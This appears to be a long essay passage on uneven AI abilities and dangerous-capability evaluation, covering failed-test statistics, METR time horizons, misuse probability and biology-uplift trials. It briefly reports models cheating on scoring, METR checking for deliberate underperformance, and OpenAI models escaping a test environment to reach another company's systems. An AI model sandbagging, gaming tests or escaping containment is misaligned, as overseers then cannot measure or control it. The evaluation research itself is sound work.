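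The factor of two depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line. Everyday requests cluster around common subjects, where models have had the most training text, so an ordinary user may encounter fewer gaps than the user in the theory. Developers can also aim new training data at the gaps instead of scattering it at random. Gans offers a way to reason about reliability but does not measure any real system. Users can learn from experience where an AI is reliable, but in the theory they learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways.

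### Safeguards built for human error

Institutions have spent centuries learning to catch human mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one, and count the instruments so that none stays inside the patient.

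Such safeguards work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong usually gets others wrong too. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often say "I don't know" when a question is beyond them.

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models give few signs of where they will make mistakes. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. They add that a model that correctly explains what makes a product profitable may still make basic mistakes about what money is. If a new accountant makes a mistake with sales tax, a manager can review the accountant's other tax work, but the manager would not know where to look after a similar mistake by a model.

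The description of AI errors as seemingly random now looks only partly right. The leading model in Humanity's First Exam failed the same few prompts almost every time, though a user could hardly have guessed which ones.

This affects which safeguards will help. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which would soon try a person's patience. The rewording matters because repeating the question in the same words does little about an error that recurs every time. Rewording will help less if the model misreads a picture however the question is phrased.

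They also propose training models to make more humanlike mistakes, by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. That would make people's existing instincts about error more accurate. Until then, they advise using AI only for decisions that suit the system's actual abilities. An organisation can follow this advice only if it knows where the system is reliable, which the user in Gans's theory can't see.

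### From perceived ability to perceived danger

These findings are about what people expect a model to get right and how much they trust it. What they imply about danger depends on the kind of harm. Someone who sees Claude miscount mugs may become less worried about weapons than the evidence justifies, but more worried about accidents. The added worry about accidents would be reasonable if a hospital were about to let the model set drug doses.

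A brilliant success can also increase both fear and trust. After reading about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a person might be more afraid that criminals will misuse Claude and more willing to let it manage the family's money. Both reactions would be stronger than they should be if the person assumed that anything able to prove such a theorem must be good at easier things.

Direct evidence about perceived catastrophic risk is missing. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants about mass casualties or loss of control. People who trust a parenting chatbot less may not fear AI less, and could even fear it more. General surveys of public fears don't settle the matter either. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that the most common fears were job loss (64%) and cognitive dependency (56%). We can't tell from these figures whether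 seeing a model fail or succeed had changed anyone's fears.

An experiment could test fairly easily how a model's successes and mistakes affect people's fear of it. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups a famous proof by the model, a silly mistake, both or neither, then ask each group how likely the model is to help with an attack, cause an accident or escape human control. They could also ask people to predict how well the model performs at specific dangerous skills that specialists have already tested, which would show whether a change in fear made people more accurate.

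In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered the objection that any machine must fail at some questions. He replied that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake. He added that catching a machine out is a "petty triumph" over that one machine and proves nothing about others. A mistake by one model is weak evidence about its competitors and even weaker evidence about its successors.

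Many people seem to distinguish what AI can do now from what it may do later. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (September 2026), VandeHei and Allen called AI underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that experts and the public have very different views of where the technology is heading.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected it to be able to do at least 80%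 of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

The public and Anthropic's staff disagree about the future of AI but agree about the present. This is some evidence that silly mistakes have not led the public to underrate today's models badly, though both groups could be wrong in the same way. Part of the disagreement about the future may come from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. But the staff also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and many will profit if it comes, so their forecasts are not a neutral standard for judging everyone else's.

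## What a failed test says about a dangerous ability

An evaluator can test whether a model could help with a cyberattack by setting up a practice network and asking the model to break in, rather than guessing from its proofs or its trouble with mugs. A success is fairly easy to interpret, but a failure is harder because the model may lack the skill, or may have it and fail for another reason, such as a confusing instruction or a missing tool.

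### Abilities that a test can hide

Infants and animals cannot explain why they failed a test, so psychologists who study them face the same problem. They distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the correct form but has made a slip. If the same person can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they never learned the language, they lack the knowledge.

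Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged AI researchers to adopt this distinction and described how it had helped psychologists. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists put on puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They apparently knew that unsupported objects fall, and dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands.

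Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who grew up with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Sign language removed the most obvious obstacle, so his failure was much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak.

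Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this reasoning to language models. They discuss how a test can place extra demands on a model that are unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models could distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied." Asking a model to name the better sentence often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two. A model can therefore follow a rule of grammar in its predictions and still be bad at answering questions about grammar. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the ability in its probabilities.

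Unequal conditions can also make people look better than models. In one experiment, people outperformed models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen (2023) put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Too little computation can also hide an ability, as the effect of reasoning effort on Humanity's First Exam suggests. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can do extra computation internally, without writing any intermediate text. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of computation it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Two processes inside a model can also interfere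 with each other. One small network had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers.

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell a hidden ability from a missing one. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried a scrambled alphabet. If it begins q, d, m, x, b, t, and qdm changes to qdb, then dmx should change to dmt. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version also required counting positions in an unfamiliar list,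 which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

Both sides accept that the models failed. Giving the models a program that counts would help settle what the failure means, since a model that can reason by analogy should then succeed. Without such a check, someone who believes in hidden abilities could blame any failure on some obstacle. Their explanation is convincing when they name the obstacle and the model succeeds once it is gone. Who could remove the obstacle also matters for judging danger, and anyone planning a cyberattack already has a computer that can count.

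### Scores that overstate an ability

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review focuses more on the opposite error, where benchmarks make models look more capable than they are. One cause is contamination, where the training data contain the test questions or close copies of them. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

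A system can also reach the right answer by a method that won't work elsewhere. A neural network described in 2018 was highly accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in its training images of malignant lesions than in those of benign ones. Exams written for people have a related weakness. A bar exam may predict how well a human candidate will do as a lawyer, but that prediction depends on the candidate not having memorised large parts of the internet.

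The GPT-4 result is strong evidence of contamination, though the later questions might also have been harder. Comparing human programmers' scores on the two sets would show whether they were.

Mitchell also claims more broadly that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. A recent test gives this some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index. This shows that even the highest score so far doesn't guarantee professional work. The result doesn't make the index worthless, because a model could miss that standard and still do much of the work.

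Contamination causes false alarms in tests of dangerous abilities. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of virology questions may look more useful to an attacker than it is. It is usually more dangerous for a test to miss an ability the model has, because people are then falsely reassured. Yet Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models routinely ask whether a success is genuine but almost never ask whether a failure is.

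### How far a failure should move an estimate

Bayes' rule can put numbers on this. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. Let f be the probability that a model with the ability fails anyway. After a failure,

chance that the model has the ability = 0.5f / (0.5f + 0.5) = f / (1 + f)

An evaluator learns almost nothing from a failed test if a model with the ability would usually fail it too. If the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a failure lowers that estimate to 9% when an able model would fail 10% of the time, but only to 47% when an able model would fail 90% of the time.

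More tries can make failure stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability. If a model with the ability succeeds on one try in ten and the tries are independent, the chance f that it fails all n tries is 0.9ⁿ. But a missing tool or a misleading instruction can make every try fail. If there is a 30% chance of such an obstacle, f becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Failed tries | Chance of the ability if the test is sound | Chance of the ability if there is a 30% risk of a hidden obstacle |
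|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 23% |

Fifty failures nearly rule out the ability if the test is sound. But if there is a 30% chance that something in the setup keeps the model from showing the ability, no number of further failures can bring the estimated chance that the model has it below 23%, so the evaluator would do better to change the setup. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra failed a dozen prompts almost every time, which suggests that such persistent failures are common among leading models.

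The same rule applies to contamination. A single pass would prove that a model has the ability if models without it could never pass. But suppose leaked answers let models without the ability pass 60% of the time, while models with it pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the estimated chance that the model has the ability from 50% to only 60%.

### Elicitation and the best of many tries

Elicitation aims to make f smaller. Evaluators rewrite prompts, supply tools, allow more reasoning and sometimes train the model further on the kind of task they are testing. They may also need a version of the model without its usual safety training, because a refusal to help with an attack doesn't show whether the model could help.

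METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models, first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use this stage to choose the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Keeping the sets separate stops them from tuning the setup to the tasks that count towards the result. They also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish, and whether it passed any task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

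Evaluators of dangerous abilities often report whether a model succeeded at least once in many tries, a measure called pass@k, because an attacker can also try many times. A model that breaks into a practice network on 5% of tries has a 64% chance of getting in at least once over 20 independent tries. After a model's release, users also find better prompts and build better tools, so an evaluator who reports only typical results may underestimate what the model will do a few months later.

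Scoring a model by the best of its many attempts can overstate its ability when lucky guesses are likely. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 94% chance of producing at least one right answer in ten tries. The score is most informative when guesses rarely succeed and the person using the model can recognise a success. An intruder knows at once whether an attack on a computer has worked, but someone with ten different laboratory recipes may have no quick way to tell which one works.

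A model might also fail a test on purpose, and just repeating the test would not reveal this. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the review helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely and also uncovered many cases of cheating.

### Capability thresholds and inability arguments

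The leading developers have published safety frameworks, policies that link the strength of their safeguards to what their models can do. In each field, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology in 2025, for example, was the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. Separate thresholds suit jagged systems, since a model can be above the threshold in one field and far below it in another.

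If a model stays below a threshold, its developer can make an inability argument, claiming that the model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. Evaluators can't run a real biological attack, so they use safer and usually easier substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems. They reason that if a model fails the easier task, it could not manage the harder one. This applies the human rule about difficulty to models, which can break it. Bhatia's puzzle solver, for example, handled scrambled boards but failed on solved ones. The argument also requires evaluators to elicit the model's abilities well and leave some margin for improvements after release.

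When a model passes the substitute tests, the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it fails them, even though passing doesn't prove that the model could do the harmful thing.

Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it released the model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Claude Opus 4, though it had been for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI said it was treating its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice the kind of help described in its threshold.

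Arguments that models can't automate AI research have weakened in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests in this field, meaning it scored too near the top for the tests to rule out greater ability. Anthropic also asked some of its staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher. They know the work well, but their answers are opinions and they have a stake in the company.

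In November 2026, the outside evaluator METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that a more recent Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research and development. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

A model can speed up research long before it automates all of it, so a threshold defined as full automation would miss the speedup. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions another METR study from the same month, which suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

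A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability can no longer use a model's failed tests to argue that the model is safe. It has to show that its safeguards would stop people from using the ability, even though the model may not have it.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, places tasks on a scale of human time instead of giving a single pass or fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

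METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 0.6, the model's success rate would reach 80% only on tasks about a fifth as long as h.

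A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which tasks fall into which group.

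The 50% figure also doesn't account for the consequences of failure. Someone who can retry freely may be content with a 50% success rate, but a plan that must work the first time needs a much higher one. METR publishes 80% horizons, but it considers 99% horizons impractical because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short.

The tasks are narrower than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are experienced but new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the project might finish it much sooner. METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

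### METR's findings in November 2026

Time horizons are growing faster than they used to. METR (2026) reports that they doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or slightly more than tripled each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that they now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

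METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, we can't tell from the results how much harder a task it could have managed. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

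Long tasks are also hard to time. Most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In a pseudonymous post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to see how much such errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons moved much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

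Doubling a horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, so this unevenness doesn't account for the recent gains.

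### Work that no program can score

METR's update also included tasks that require judgement and have no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

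AI developers see a similar gap in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

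Faisal reports results from the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare real work with METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The exact ratios depend on one person's adjustments and extrapolations, but the direction of the gap agrees with OpenAI's own account and with Hong's test.

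The gap supports Mitchell's warning about benchmarks, though it doesn't show what the models lack. They may have the ability but not the background information that every employee has.

Poor results on office work are also weak reassurance about harms that don't resemble office work. Breaking into a computer is more like METR's scored tasks than like a researcher's everyday work, and models have already entered real companies' systems during security tests.

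## Which harms need one strong skill and which need many

Whether a model's mistakes prevent a harm depends on how many things have to go right and how serious the consequences of a failure are for the person attempting it. A thief trying car doors in a large car park needs only one unlocked car and loses little at each locked one. Someone forging a passport has to get the paper, the photograph and the printing right together, and one bad detail can get them arrested at the border.

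### One lucky try or twenty careful steps

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task on 5% of its tries. If one success is enough, failures cost nothing and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success on each try. Over 100 tries, that comes to 99.4%.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and all of them must work. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and tries each step once, has a 36% chance of finishing (0.95²⁰). But when one success is enough, even a model that fails 95% of the time will almost always succeed given enough tries.

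The long task becomes much easier if someone can check each step and repeat it when it fails. With up to three tries, the chance that a step fails every time is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to (1 − 0.05³)²⁰, or 99.75%.

Both of the high figures assume that failing is free. In practice a failed try may alert the police, use up materials that are hard to replace, or prompt the target to improve its defences. Let d be the chance that a failed try ends the whole attempt. When one success is enough and there is no limit on tries, the chance of ever succeeding is

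p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Each try succeeds with probability p, and fails and ends the attempt with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it changes nothing, so only the ratio of those two probabilities matters. The table limits the one-success task to 100 tries, which makes almost no difference unless failed tries never end the attempt (d = 0).

| Chance that a failed try ends the attempt | One success needed, 5% per try, up to 100 tries | 20 steps needed, 95% per try, up to three tries per step |
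|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% | 99.75% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 34% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 59% |
| 100% | 5% | 36% |

If each failure carries a 10% risk of being caught, the chance of success falls by about two-thirds in the one-success task but by only a tenth in the 20-step task, which involves far fewer failures. A model with a 5% success rate fails 19 times, on average, for every success, while a model that gets 95% of steps right fails only about once in all 20 steps. Detection therefore becomes less effective as models become more reliable.

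An unnoticed mistake also ends the attempt, because later steps build on it. Retries help only someone who can tell that a step has failed. Many of the models Sun and colleagues tested were much better at solving problems than at spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer, so a model checking its own work may get less from retries than the table suggests.

### When the same mistake keeps coming back

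These calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the others, but the errors of leading models are not independent. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra failed the same few prompts in Humanity's First Exam almost every time.

Suppose the 5% success rate arises because a model can always break into one practice computer in 20 and never into the other 19. A hundred tries against one randomly chosen computer would then succeed 5% of the time, instead of the 99.4% expected if each try had an independent 5% chance. But an attacker who doesn't care which computer it is can try 100 different ones, and would again have a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one. Consistent failure on the same computers therefore protects a particular target much better than it protects the public as a whole.

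How errors cluster also affects a model's chance of finishing a long task. If a model always fails the same 5% of steps, its chance of finishing 20 randomly chosen steps is 36%, however many times it retries. Errors could instead cluster in bad runs, for example when a model misreads the instructions at the start and gets everything afterwards wrong. In the extreme case, where 5% of runs fail completely and the rest go perfectly, the model finishes all 20 steps 95% of the time without retries.

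### Judging a system by its best or its worst work

People who judge AI by its best work and people who judge it by its worst tend to disagree about how capable it is. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) explains when each standard is appropriate. Best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as in research where a correct proof settles the problem and is easy to check. Worst-case performance matters more when one failure can be catastrophic, and Coey's example is a chatbot that contributes to a user's psychosis. A self-driving car has to meet both standards, because it should sense the road better than a person and also avoid mistakes no person would make.

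Someone judging whether a model could help a criminal should look at its best answers, because the harm comes from the model doing the job well. Caution usually means looking at the worst answers instead. A hospital choosing an assistant, for example, should worry about those because they are the ones that hurt patients.

Coey also claims that worst-case performance is a "lagging indicator". By the time a very uneven system's weakest skill reaches human level, its average and best skills will be far beyond that level. Anyone who waits for the silly mistakes to stop before taking the system seriously will have waited too long. Coey therefore calls planning around the worst case "closer to the opposite of caution" here, although it is normally considered prudent.

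The argument is convincing for harms that need one strong skill. It needs more care for harms with many steps, where the weakest step sets the limit, but that step need not depend on the system's weakest skill overall. Finding a flaw in a program doesn't require counting coffee mugs, for example, so a model's errors in counting them wouldn't slow an attacker. The weaknesses worth tracking are those in the skills that a particular harm requires.

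Coey also wrote in May 2026 that the gap between models' best and worst work was growing, and that their worst was still well below human level. Humanity's First Exam later made the second claim less clear, since most of the models it tested beat the human average on elementary questions but still failed some of those questions every time. If the weakest skills are now catching up quickly, the lag will be shorter than Coey implied, but the order of events will be the same.

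In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues expect that in computer work, risks from incompetence, such as false information, will shrink as models improve, while risks from malicious use will persist or grow. They had six models rate 609 tasks from computer occupations, and human experts checked some of the ratings. Most of the models flagged misuse by malicious actors on all 74 high-risk tasks and on 12% of the low-risk ones. The ratings were all made at one point in time, so they show where misuse is a concern but don't test the forecast.

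### Narrow specialists and all-round systems

Two models with the same average skill can have very different chances of finishing a long task. In a hypothetical 20-step task, a model gets three tries at each step, with no penalty for failed tries and a perfect check of each result. A model that succeeds on 90.3% of tries at every step finishes the task 98% of the time. A model that succeeds on 95% of tries at 19 of the steps but only 1% at the last also averages 90.3%, but it finishes only 3% of the time.

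A human partner for the uneven model needs only one skill, the ability to do that last step. If the partner can do it with 95% reliability, the two together finish 99.75% of the time, which is better than the even model working alone.

Coey describes the general case with a model that economists call O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The output of a job is the product of how well each task in it goes. If it is cheap to divide the job and give each task to whoever does it better, output reaches

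max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

where hᵢ is the person's skill at task i and aᵢ is the AI's. Gaps in the AI's abilities then cost nothing wherever the person is competent.

Some jobs don't divide so neatly. Coey notes that the gains from AI will be limited if people can only hand over bundles of tasks that each mix things it does well with things it does badly. Companies and criminals both have a strong incentive to reorganise such jobs, but criminals have fewer options because each specialist they recruit is another person who might go to the police.

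This arithmetic helps explain why Morris and colleagues think a narrow specialist may remain dependent on people. They also argue that planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system rarely depends on one narrow skill, and takes a combination of reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. They therefore hypothesize that as the gaps close, a rising general floor may be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

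Morris and colleagues also expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely, because it gives specialised skills more to build on. They recommend tracking the floor as well as the peaks, since developers' capability thresholds mainly detect peaks.

Nobody has tested either hypothesis properly. Researchers could run the same simulated attacks using models with different skill profiles, both alone and with human partners, and see whether a model's average score or its weakest relevant score better predicts success. If Morris and colleagues are right about specialists, the weakest score should matter most when models work alone and much less when they have a partner.

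The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides a little of the evidence needed. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, built a practice network with nine stages and published results for the first three. Models increasingly completed the easiest stage but seldom the other two. This is what we would expect if weak skills hold back models that work alone, though the harder stages may have been too hard for those models in every respect.

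That obstacle has since weakened in software. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and went through several stages of an attack to reach the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. AI systems that act on their own raise other questions too, but deliberate misuse involves a person from the start.

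### What a person adds to a model

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, compares misuse to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group, and the rungs are what they already have, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials and access. A model can add rungs by explaining, planning, writing code or troubleshooting. A state laboratory may need only one more rung, while a novice may need most of them.

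A model can't supply every step toward a harm. CSIS points out that someone who has an explanation of uranium enrichment still needs centrifuges. The O-ring formula multiplies the scores for each task, so a person who can't get an essential material scores zero overall, however good the model's advice is.

Uplift is how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other help available. The comparison matters because a model may give excellent instructions that anyone could have found with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers usually give one group a model and the internet, and another group the internet alone.

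Studies also report how much models help people in several ways that are easy to confuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology laboratory procedure, compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 34%. If 50% had succeeded, it would become 82%.

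### Biology questions and laboratory work

Models now outperform specialists on many written tests in biology. The institute asked people with doctorates or equivalent experience to answer open-ended questions about experiments, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. By 2025, the best models scored about 60% higher than these experts in biology. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, they scored nearly 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from the kind of photographs a novice might take.

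These comparisons put a model against an expert and leave out the person who would have to use the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts with internet access had taken four of the eight sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

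That is a large effect, but accuracy started low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, a slightly smaller ratio than the study's own estimate. Most answers were still wrong. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

The largest test of physical work found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' filters that normally block dangerous answers were off.

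Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and objectives but no instructions, and could not ask another person for help. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

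The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few finishers, the result is compatible with anything from a roughly fourfold reduction in completion to a 2.6-fold increase.

Participants with models did better on most of the other measures. Among them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures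 and were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but retries didn't get more of them to the end, partly because time was limited and a biological procedure can take days. Retries also help only if the person changes whatever went wrong, and someone who has misunderstood the task will repeat the mistake even when working more carefully.

### Whose mistakes held the novices back

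An obvious explanation for the poor results is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get from doing a job and can't easily pick up from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped, while people who had one became less convinced that it was helping.

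In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that a person can do entirely at a computer.

Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, only 29 had a workable plan. The notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose a method that would not have worked. Twelve of the 29 completed the task, or 41%. The original records had suggested that nearly everyone made this choice correctly, because 56 of the 60 had asked for the right materials, but many had requested several options at once. Measured against those 56, the success rate was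 21%, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Even so, it changes what the trial implies about later models, because developers can correct a model's bad advice but not a user's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that mattered and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

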